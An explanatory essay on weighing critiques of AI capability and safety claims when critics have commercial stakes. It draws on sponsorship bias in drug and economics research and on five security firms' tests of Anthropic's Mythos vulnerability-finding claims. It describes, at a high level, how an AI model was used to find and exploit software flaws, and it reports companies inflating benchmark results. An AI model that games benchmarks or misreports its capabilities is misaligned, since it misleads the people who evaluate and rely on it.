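# How to weigh critiques of AI capability and safety claims when the critic has a commercial interest

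## Who publishes critiques of AI claims, and what they stand to gain

Companies, academics and nonprofit groups check what AI developers say about the capabilities and safety of their systems and publish objections, and many of these critics earn their living in the same market. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Within two days, Stanislav Fort had published a test of small, cheap models on some of the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he wrote that it was an overstatement to suggest that such work depends on one restricted model. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company whose own AI system finds and patches security flaws using models from several developers. AISLE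 benefits if readers agree with him, though he may still be right.

### Claims, critiques and replications

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, how well, and under what conditions. Anthropic made one when it wrote that AI models can now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. A safety claim is a statement about how likely a system is to cause harm, through misuse or malfunction, and how well its safeguards work. The two kinds can overlap. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software as a reason for not releasing it to everyone, so it was advertising the model and warning about it in the same announcement.

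A claimant makes a claim, and a critic publishes a critique, meaning an argument or test intended to show that the claim is false, overstated or badly supported. Readers often think a critic has made the most serious of these charges when the critic has made a milder one. Fort, for example, wrote that the results Anthropic described were real and that Mythos was almost certainly very capable. He objected to how exclusive Anthropic had made the capability sound.

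A rebuttal is a published answer to a critique. Google researchers wrote one in 2024 after critics, including an employee of the chip-design software company Synopsys, disputed the results of AlphaChip, Google's AI method for laying out computer chips. A replication is an attempt to reproduce a reported result with the same method or a stated variation of it. People disagree about how far the method can vary before the test no longer counts as a replication. Fort gave his models the faulty piece of code, while Anthropic gave its model whole programs. Semgrep, a company that sells code scanners, ran a test closer to Anthropic's conditions, according to the online essay *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*

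Four technical words come up in nearly all of these disputes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generating text, and that may form the core of a larger system. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. A scaffold is the software around a model that chooses its inputs, gives it tools and checks its outputs. A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems.

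These distinctions affect which products customers pay for. If an open-weight model can do a job, customers have less reason to pay for a restricted one, and the scaffold, which is what AISLE sells, becomes the product worth buying. Fort's subtitle is "Why the moat is the system, not the model." "Moat" is a business term for an advantage that keeps competitors out.

### What the interested parties sell

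A party has a commercial interest in a claim if it would gain or lose money from readers believing the claim. Whether it would gain or lose depends on what it sells.

Companies that sell AI models gain when readers trust a competitor's claims less. Uljan Sharka runs Domyn, a European developer of open-source models that competes with the large American companies. In September 2026 he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about their safety concerns. *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026) reports his argument that the technology had plateaued, that the labs had trained the frightening behaviour into their models, and that they talked of doom to prop up their valuations before selling shares to the public. Buyers who believe him have less reason to pay for the American models and more reason to consider Domyn's. The American companies, which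 make such claims themselves, often criticise each other too. Axios' *AI infighting hits a boiling point* recounts how Anthropic ran a commercial mocking OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "dishonest."

A company that builds its product on other people's models has a more divided interest. AISLE needs customers to believe that AI can find security flaws but that no single model is indispensable, so it has reason to overstate what AI can do in general and to play down Anthropic's claims for its own model. Fort's article serves both needs, because he welcomed the Mythos announcement as validation of the whole field but disputed the part that would send customers to Anthropic. In a later comment on *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* he wrote that, on the public evidence, AISLE matches Mythos at discovering unknown flaws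 and sometimes surpasses it. A similar interest lies behind *IB²*, a less heated work by Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), who all work for Iterate.ai, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. They argue that a benchmark score belongs to a whole deployed system, including the service that hosts the model and the software around it, and that published benchmarks wrongly credit it to the named model.

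Companies that sell a remedy benefit when the problem looks worse. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against cyberattacks, and all joined Project Glasswing as launch partners. An announcement that AI has made attacks cheap to carry out benefits them as well as Anthropic, so they all have an incentive to exaggerate that capability claim. The incentive is reversed for safety claims. A security vendor that publishes ways to trick a chatbot, and also sells the filter that blocks them, gains if readers think the chatbot's own safeguards are poor.

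People who sell tests, test data or rankings can benefit from supporting or disputing AI claims, depending on who pays them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about the funding or the access, and that both became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). A test maker paid by the company making a claim has a reason to let an inflated claim stand to keep that customer happy. A test maker without such a customer may gain from arguing that the old tests are no longer useful and the announced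 scores mean little.

The same problem arises with the outside firms that AI companies hire to examine their models. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first evaluator working inside the company. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites two people who knew of the talks as saying that, until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what such reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic answered that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, though it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details but does not want to approve whole reports. A company would ask for much the same control whether it had a legitimate worry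 about secrets or wanted to avoid bad news, so outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is behind the request.

The company selling the criticised model has at least as much at stake as its critics, and it usually stands to gain from overstating both capability and safety. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners free credits for Mythos Preview and set the price afterwards at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. By October it was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified. Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, but the version of one model that it submitted to the LM Arena leaderboard was specially tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the public version. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* that the results "were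 fudged a little bit."

Academics and nonprofit groups have interests too, even where they sell nothing. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* lists rivalries, academic competition and intellectual beliefs as possible conflicts of interest. A professor known for doubting AI loses standing if the doubts turn out wrong. A charity founded to warn about AI may lose donors if the danger looks small. Technology companies are also a major source of money for research into their own products, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out. These interests favour whatever conclusion the author has already defended or the funder would like to hear, so they do not all push in the same direction. They are also harder to see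 than a job title.

### Interest, bias, error and dishonesty

Sharka's accusation of lying combines four claims that need separate evidence. The first is that an author has an interest, which a payroll or a list of shareholders can establish. The second is that the interest biased the work, perhaps by leading the author to choose an easier test or a stronger adjective. This is difficult to show in a single case, since nobody can see the study the same author would have written with nothing at stake. The third is that what the author claimed is false, which only evidence about the claim can settle. The fourth is that the author was dishonest, either by asserting something they believed to be false or by concealing something they knew the reader would need. Proving this takes evidence of what the author knew, such as an internal message or a colleague's account.

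The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says a potential for conflict exists when a secondary interest, such as financial gain, *may* influence judgment about a primary one, such as the validity of research. It adds that a relationship does not always mean a problematic influence. The European Association of Science Editors likewise tells authors in its *Declaration of competing interests* that declaring an interest "does not necessarily imply any bias in the work."

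Sharka was right that companies preparing to sell shares gain if investors think their technology is powerful enough to be frightening. But his evidence that they were lying was mainly his own years of building such systems, which cannot show what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. The two companies replied that their fears come from private testing of models he has never seen, which is relevant, though outsiders cannot easily check it. If having a stake in the answer were enough to prove lying, Sharka would be lying too, since he sells the alternative. He told VandeHei that the accusation was "the truth for me," and there is no particular reason to doubt that he meant it, even if he was mistaken. Whether the technology had plateaued is a separate question that only evidence about the models can settle. In February, Bengio and colleagues, drawing on more than 100 experts, had found that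 capabilities were improving faster than many experts had anticipated. That counts against Sharka, though they also thought a later plateau possible.

The Llama 4 case is more borderline. Even if every number Meta reported was accurate, readers who assumed the leaderboard score belonged to the downloadable model would have been misled. Whether that was dishonest depends on what the people at Meta expected readers to think. LeCun's remark is some evidence here because he had been a senior scientist at the company, whereas a competitor's remark that Meta had money at stake would have added nothing.

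An author with a commercial interest can also publish findings that go against it. Stenstrom and colleagues concede that they found no documented case of a published benchmark blaming a model for a fault of the service hosting it, which is the error their method is supposed to expose. This concession shows that they did not write everything to suit their employer's business, but it does not prove that the rest of their paper is sound. They also keep their test questions secret, so outsiders cannot check the scores by rerunning the test.

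### Disclosed, undisclosed and unstated interests

A disclosure is a statement, in or beside a publication, of its authors' interests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), in which academics grade AI companies on how open they are, includes a thorough one. It lists the authors' personal ties to industry and those of the Stanford institutes that house the project, using a deliberately broad definition of a tie. It also states that the institutes' ties did not affect the scoring. Readers can consider the listed ties when weighing the scores, but they have to take that assurance on trust.

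An interest is undisclosed when a publication gives readers no way to see it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes an example, a 2024 article in which seventeen authors called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. Five of them had for-profit ties that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. A later note on the article acknowledged that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" without naming any. Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden," which suggests a motive they do not establish. They also have a conviction at stake, since they want regulators to act sooner. Their complaint about the omission is still valid, but who signed the article does not affect the strength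 of its argument about evidence.

Undisclosed competing interests are common in at least one neighbouring field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined 227 publications whose authors had expressly declared no competing interests and found disclosable ties to industry in 42% of them. Some of those authors probably forgot or read the question narrowly, and ICMJE uses the word "misconduct" only for purposeful failure to report.

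Fort's article belongs to neither group. His name is at the top, his position at AISLE is at the bottom, and in between he describes what AISLE builds, but he never states that AISLE gains if the argument persuades readers. Obvious but unstated interests like this are normal on company blogs, and they occur in academic work too. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) notes that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs leading conferences on language AI, had no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement. Sometimes a journalist discloses the interest instead, as VandeHei did when he told readers that Sharka was pitching a competing product.

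A byline gives an author's employer but leaves out shares, consulting work and what the employer means to do with the result. AISLE, for instance, has since used Fort's test in a marketing article, *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*. Labels added by other people can also miss affiliations. In their reference list, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any paper that a for-profit AI company published, or that has more than half its authors affiliated with one. The reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish on their own models get an asterisk, but a university-published article with five industry-tied authors out of seventeen would not.

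## How a commercial interest changes a study without any false statement

A study involves many choices, often with several defensible options. An author who keeps picking the option that suits an employer can produce a slanted study in which every sentence is true. The best evidence for this comes from medicine, because drug companies have repeatedly tested the same pairs of drugs and disagreed about which was better.

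In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with one another. Drug companies had fully or partly funded 33 of them. The researchers replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" in the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials and hid the doses. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured. They chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 abstracts, and in 19 of the 21 from peer-reviewed papers.

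A single measure cannot rank the three drugs in the circle that the title describes. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled the symptom scores from 78 such trials, with 13,558 participants, and found that olanzapine did better than risperidone and quetiapine, and that risperidone did better than quetiapine. This suggests the contradiction came from how companies set up and summarised individual trials, rather than from the drugs. Researchers use the term "sponsorship bias" for the tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for them or employs their authors.

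### Choosing the claim, the task and the baseline

A company that wants to challenge a competitor can choose which of the competitor's claims to attack. If a developer has made ten claims about a model and one is weak, a critic who tests only that one and reports the failure accurately will leave many readers doubting the other nine. The food industry has made a similar choice about which research questions to pay for. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a survey of projects with food-industry sponsors, in which 40% dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% with highly processed food. Even if all the exercise studies were sound, the public would learn more about exercise than about the sponsors' products.

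A reader can detect this in a critique of an AI system by listing the claimant's main claims and marking the ones the critic tested. Fort tested only one of the main claims in the Mythos announcement, the claim of exclusivity.

The critic then has to turn the claim into a task. Heres and colleagues give the example of a company that runs a trial on weight gain, comparing its own drug, already known to cause little, with one known to cause a lot. The result will be correct, but it was predictable before the trial. An AI company can do the same by testing a competitor's system on the kind of problem its own system handles best.

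An invented example shows how much an honest choice of task can matter. Two AI systems, Alder and Birch, look for flaws in software. Some flaws sit within a single file, and others arise only from how several files work together. Alder finds 70% of the single-file flaws and 50% of the multi-file ones. Birch finds 90% and 10%, respectively. Each system's maker builds a test of 100 flaws.

| Test | Alder finds | Birch finds |
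|---|---|---|
| Birch's maker: 90 single-file, 10 multi-file | 63 + 5 = 68 | 81 + 1 = 82 |
| Alder's maker: 40 single-file, 60 multi-file | 28 + 30 = 58 | 36 + 6 = 42 |

Both companies report true scores, and both can defend their test. Birch's maker can argue that most flaws are simple, and Alder's maker can argue that complicated flaws are harder for people to find. If *s* is the share of multi-file flaws in the test, Alder scores 70 − 20*s* per cent and Birch scores 90 − 80*s* per cent, so Alder overtakes Birch when *s* passes one third. Readers need the score for each kind of flaw, not just the total, to work out which system would suit their own software. A critique should therefore break down its scores by type of task and explain the mix. Fort's test on isolated code and Anthropic's on whole programs differed in much this way.

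Authors have the same freedom with the baseline, the rival method or model used for comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* also cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials. Most of the industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's own drugs, or the same drug at a different dose. Such a trial can show that a drug works, but not that it works better than a competitor's. The equivalent in AI is to compare a new system with last year's models or the cheapest version of a competitor's. A reader can check whether the comparison includes what an informed customer would have considered buying on the date of the test.

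### Effort, scoring and repeated attempts

Even when the task is fair and the baseline is strong, one side's system may get more care than the other's. In a drug trial, the difference is largely in the dose. Studies in the mid-1990s had suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses cause more movement disorders with no extra benefit. Heres and colleagues found that risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, while competitors consistently used more, in some cases up to 12 mg. Companies testing their drugs against olanzapine often stopped at 15 mg, which ruled out the more effective dose of 20 mg. Patients also have to build up gradually to a full dose of risperidone, but not of olanzapine, so a short trial leaves less time at the full risperidone dose. In many trials the doses broke no rule, because they followed the manufacturer's package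 insert.

An AI model's settings matter in much the same way as a drug's dose. They include the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use, the time it gets and the scaffold around it. A company's engineers know the best settings for their own system and may have spent months finding them. If they then run the competitor's model with its default settings, they can report the results truthfully, but readers will take them as a comparison of the models themselves. Readers can check whether the critic published the settings for both models, how it chose them, and whether the competitor's documentation recommends different ones. Heres and colleagues proposed asking the competitor to suggest the dose for its own drug, and it would work equally well to ask an AI competitor to suggest the settings for its own model.

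Somebody has to decide which results count as successes. A company that wants to show its drug is about as good as a competitor's can run a non-inferiority trial, in which it decides how much worse the drug may do and still pass. Heres and colleagues found trials that would have accepted a drug with just over 60% of the competitor's effect. Researchers must also choose how to handle patients who drop out. They can carry each patient's last score forward to the end of the trial or count only the patients who stayed, and sometimes only one of the two methods yields a significant difference.

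AI tests involve similar decisions about whether a half-correct answer gets any credit, whether a refusal counts as a failure, and whether a false positive, such as a reported software flaw that does not exist, loses points. If there is no penalty for false positives, a system can get a perfect score by flagging every line of code. If the critic has published the raw answers, a reader can score them again under another reasonable rule and check whether the ranking changes. It also helps to know whether the critic chose the rule before seeing the answers.

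The number of attempts affects results more than most readers expect. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent tries. An author could report 83% for one model and 30% for an equally capable one, and both figures would be accurate. Repeating statistical tests has a similar effect. Twenty independent comparisons between two equally good systems, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one "significant" difference. Statisticians can correct for this, but Heres and colleagues noticed that one research group did so in one trial and not in a comparable one. A careful critic states how many times each system ran, how many versions they tried, and whether the score is an average or a best result.

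### Publication and headlines

A company can also decide not to publish a finished study. In most fields nobody can count these unpublished studies. But American drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in seeking approval, so the FDA holds results that never reached a journal. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues took the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials, which covered more than 12,000 patients, and compared them with what journals had published.

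*Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) summarises what happened to 74 antidepressant trials that the FDA reviewed. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, and 11 of the 14 published ones conveyed a positive result. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. The distortion varied by drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, when researchers replaced the published data with the FDA's, the effect shrank by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41% for nefazodone.

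*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the count to 105 trials and examined each source of bias separately. The FDA considered 52 of these trials negative or questionable, and 25 of the 52 were published. Ten of the 25 were reported as positive because the authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main measure for a secondary one. Another five had abstracts concluding that the treatment worked. A reader could easily have recognised only ten of the 52 trials as failures.

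*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* looked at 74 antidepressant trials and found that 23 had been published only in articles combining several trials. Just 12% of those articles addressed the original question of whether the drug worked better than a placebo. One duloxetine trial appeared in 44 publications.

An AI company that tests a competitor's model and finds it excellent usually has no duty to tell anyone, and no regulator keeps a record of such tests. Selective publication is therefore harder for outsiders to detect than any of the earlier choices. They can look for a plan that the critic published before running the test, and check whether the critic has ever published a test in which a competitor's claim held up.

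The last choice is how to describe the result. Heres and colleagues mention an abstract that detailed a statistically significant difference in the sponsor's favour, then listed the drug's unfavourable side effects without saying whether those were significant. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who studies how funding influences research, explained why such wording matters. Medical guideline writers work from a study's results, she said, but the news media often pick up its conclusions.

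Review articles show this most clearly, because their authors run no experiments and only choose and interpret other people's. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 39 that concluded it was not harmful, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. After controlling for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero found that only a tobacco tie predicted the conclusion. Many critiques of AI companies are similar, in that the critic comments on published numbers without running a new test. A reader can guard against a slanted summary by reading the results and writing a headline for them before looking at the author's.

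### Sponsorship bias across medicine and economics

The largest attempt to measure all this together is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. They combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of every 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

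Nutrition studies show a starker contrast, though in smaller samples. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a survey of studies on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 trials funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with 7 of the 19 with mixed funding or no industry funding.

Economists have found something similar where the interest is a policy rather than a product. After 2008, several central banks bought bonds on a huge scale to stimulate their economies, a policy called quantitative easing, or QE. Their own economists then studied whether it had worked. In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) gathered 54 studies of the effect on output or prices in the United States, Britain and the euro area, and recorded who employed the authors. Every central bank paper that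 assessed significance found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. The average estimate of the peak boost to output was 1.57%. Estimates in papers written entirely by central bankers were about 0.72 percentage points higher than in papers with no central bank authors, after allowing for the country and the authors' experience.

Fabo and colleagues also looked for ways the interest might have influenced the work. Central bankers used more positive adjectives in their abstracts, even for effects of the same size. They also seemed less likely to use the strict 95% standard for significance, though that evidence is weak. Those who reported larger effects on output went on to better careers. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of about half a rank, such as halfway from economist to senior economist. Of 24 central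 banks that answered a survey, nine said that management reviews every research paper before release. At Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders had opposed QE, researchers found smaller effects on output than academics did, but only two Bundesbank papers covered output, so this is suggestive at most. Fabo and colleagues also offer the innocent explanation that people who believe in such policies may choose to work at central banks.

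Weale and Wieladek (2023), who replied in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, had a stake of their own. Their first footnote discloses that they had written one of the 54 studies while working at the Bank of England. They objected that the standard regression method gives much weight to a few extreme estimates. In one comparison of estimated effects on output, adjusted for the size of each QE programme, the gap between central bankers and academics was 0.164 percentage points with the standard method. It fell to 0.062 with a method that limits the influence of extreme values and to 0.018 with one that limits it further, and neither of the smaller gaps was statistically significant. Fabo and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this objection in a 2023 follow-up to *Fifty Shades of QE*. They saw no reason to discount the extreme estimates, most of which came from influential papers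 in respected journals.

Discounting the large estimates and counting them in full are both defensible, and each side preferred the method that supported its case. Nearly all the large estimates come from papers with a high share of central bank authors, so discounting them may remove the results that a bias would produce. Counting them in full makes the finding depend on a few papers. The results on tone and careers are firmer because Weale and Wieladek confirmed them.

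### The objection that sponsors back likely winners

Companies know their products better than anyone else. If they pay only for trials they expect to win, sponsored studies will favour the sponsor even when everyone involved is scrupulous. Lundh and colleagues' averages cannot rule out this kind of selection, because the sponsored and independent studies often tested different products. The same could be true of AI critiques, since a company that already suspects a competitor's claim is false has more reason to test it than a company that believes it.

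Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of exactly the same drugs with different sponsors, to separate the effect of sponsorship from differences between the drugs. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage over the same alternatives was 49% larger when its manufacturer was involved. Oostrom found some truth in the objection that companies run trials on more effective drugs, but they also choose weaker drugs to compare them with. The 49% difference excludes both effects.

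Oostrom found that the gap was 39% when comparing company trials with unsponsored trials, and 83% when comparing trials funded by different companies. That makes sense if money is the cause, since rival companies have opposite incentives while an academic has no financial reason to prefer either drug. Disputes between AI companies look more like the trials with rival sponsors, so they may be prone to the larger bias.

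Most of the gap came from which trials were published. It shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Differences in dose, length and type of patient explained little. This raises some doubt about whether the doses that Heres and colleagues criticised biased the results much. They had called their own analysis speculative, because only rerunning a trial without the suspected flaw could show whether the flaw mattered. Still, statistical controls cannot correct for choices that nobody recorded, and antipsychotic trials made up a small part of Oostrom's sample.

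A larger project by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, has so far found a smaller effect in the same direction. It compares only trials that earlier researchers had judged similar enough to pool. In a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data, the odds ratios, a common measure of how well a treatment works, were about 10% more favourable in trials with commercial funding.

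Defenders of sponsored research also point out that it does well on standard quality checks. Lundh and colleagues found sponsored studies no worse on most of these checks and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Some of the independent trials that Heres and colleagues collected had as few as nine patients in a group, too few to show much. Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024) give their conclusion in their title, *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*. Bero, however, argued in a University of Sydney statement (2017) that quality checks should take the funding source into account, because no validated tool detects what she called "subtle but systematic biases."

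Lima and colleagues are right that company funding does not make a trial less randomised, but the standard checks deal mainly with how well a trial measured the difference between two treatments. A trial can pass all of them even if it gave the competitor's drug at a poor dose, or if it is the only one of four that the sponsor chose to publish. A good quality score is a reason to trust the measurement, but the reader still has to decide whether the comparison was fair.

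Nobody has a comparable figure for AI critiques. Researchers can measure sponsorship bias in psychiatry because companies and academics have tested the same drugs for decades on the same rating scales, and a regulator kept the results. AI developers replace their models within months, and two critics seldom run the same test on the same versions. Even in medicine, a reader cannot tell from an average over hundreds of trials whether the sponsor influenced a particular trial, so the reader still has to examine the choices behind it.

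## Five companies test Anthropic's Mythos claims

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, five security businesses published tests that bear on Anthropic's claims about the model. Two of them ran the same models on the same software flaw and reported opposite results. Most of the five published their prompts and scores, so readers can work out which testing choices led to each company's conclusion.

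### What Anthropic published

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* on the day of the announcement. They claimed large advances in both discovery, which means finding flaws in code, and exploitation, which means writing programs, called exploits, that use flaws to crash or take over a system.

To test exploitation, Anthropic gave each model five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 trials, and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, did so in two. The trade news site Help Net Security, in *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, listed conditions that limit this result. Every trial started from a crash that someone had already found, Anthropic had removed Firefox's main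 defences, and Anthropic designed and ran the test itself. These conditions don't explain the gap between the models, because both worked under them, but they do mean that 181 out of 250 isn't a success rate against a browser with its defences on.

To search for security flaws, Anthropic gave the model an isolated copy of a program and a short prompt asking it to find one. The model could read the code, run the program and test whether suspected flaws were real. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, Anthropic had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, then assigned separate copies of the model to different files. A final copy filtered out reports that were false or unimportant.

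The showcase results were a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. The first two are free operating systems, and many video services rely on FFmpeg. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

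More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so it withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents, for some of them. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use its hash to confirm that it has not changed since April, but the hash cannot show that the flaw it describes is real. Anthropic hired security contractors to check that, and they reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from those reports to the thousands that remained. But Anthropic's procedure was to send the contractors the findings it considered most severe, so the 198 may not have been typical.

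### AISLE's test on isolated code

Fort replied on 8 April, the day after the announcement, according to AISLE's *Newsroom*. He cut out the faulty function (a named block of code that does one job) from the FreeBSD and OpenBSD code and showed each one to eight models in a single prompt, without tools. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

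The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full explanation, and Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, got most of it. Fort graded the other six from B+ to F. The F went to Qwen3 32B, which had done very well on FreeBSD but classified the faulty OpenBSD code as robust.

The models had more help than Mythos Preview did. Fort told them that the FreeBSD function handled network data whose length an outsider controlled. For OpenBSD, he told them to consider what happens when a counter passes its maximum and wraps around, which is the hardest part of the flaw. He disclosed all this in his caveats, published the full transcripts, and called the scores an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

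Fort argued that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search to the right function anyway. That may be true, but his test started with that function already selected, so it didn't show whether a scaffold could find it. An operating system contains a huge number of functions, and a scaffold that flagged thousands of harmless ones along with the faulty one would be of little use.

Fort did not test exploitation directly either. He asked the models how they would approach it, and none proposed the method Mythos Preview had used. Several proposed alternatives, which AISLE did not test. Fort thought Mythos Preview might have a real advantage at exploitation, though he expected the gap to narrow if the other models had tools.

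A reader named Chase Brower then gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort called this "a very fair test" and repeated it on 9 April with seven of his eight models. Every model flagged the faulty code in every run. On the repaired code, only GPT-OSS-120b was right all three times. Qwen3 32B was right twice and Codestral once. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong in all three runs, and Google's Gemma 4 was wrong in its only run. In total, 13 of the 19 runs on the repaired code produced false alarms.

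This changes what "eight out of eight" means, because if a model flags a function both before and after the repair, its warning doesn't show whether the function is faulty. Fort deserves credit for publishing the result so quickly under his own headline. He also used it to argue for his product, writing that such errors are "exactly why the scaffold and triage layer are essential."

### How Vidoc and Semgrep reached opposite headlines

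Vidoc Security, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws, announced its conclusion in the title of *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. Semgrep announced in *Needles and haystacks* (17 April 2026) that none of five models could find two of the Mythos flaws "without extremely revealing hints." Both companies tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, on the same FreeBSD flaw.

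| FreeBSD test | Vidoc Security | Semgrep, whole file | Semgrep, one function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in view | One file, split by the model into chunks, with a separate agent for each | The file with the flaw | The function with the flaw |
| Prompt | Report only real flaws, focusing on the assigned lines | Find the vulnerability | Find the vulnerability |
| Runs per model | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Needed for the top score | Same flaw or an equivalent root cause | Right function as the main finding, plus the length limit or size of the overflow | Same as for the whole file |
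| Opus 4.6 | Top score in 3 of 3 | Right function in 7 of 8, but never as the main finding | Right function and part of the mechanism in 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Top score in 3 of 3 | Right function and part of the mechanism in 2 of 8 | Right function and part of the mechanism in 8 of 8 |

Most of the disagreement comes from how the companies divided the file. Vidoc asked the model to plan a review and split the file into chunks, then gave each chunk to a separate agent, a copy of the model that could also look at other files. In the prompt Vidoc published, chunk 30 of 42 was the faulty function, so the agent reviewing it saw much the same code as the models in Semgrep's one-function test. The companies' results in those two tests are close, but they disagree about whether narrowing the code counts as help. Semgrep treats it as a hint, while Vidoc points out that the model chose the chunks itself.

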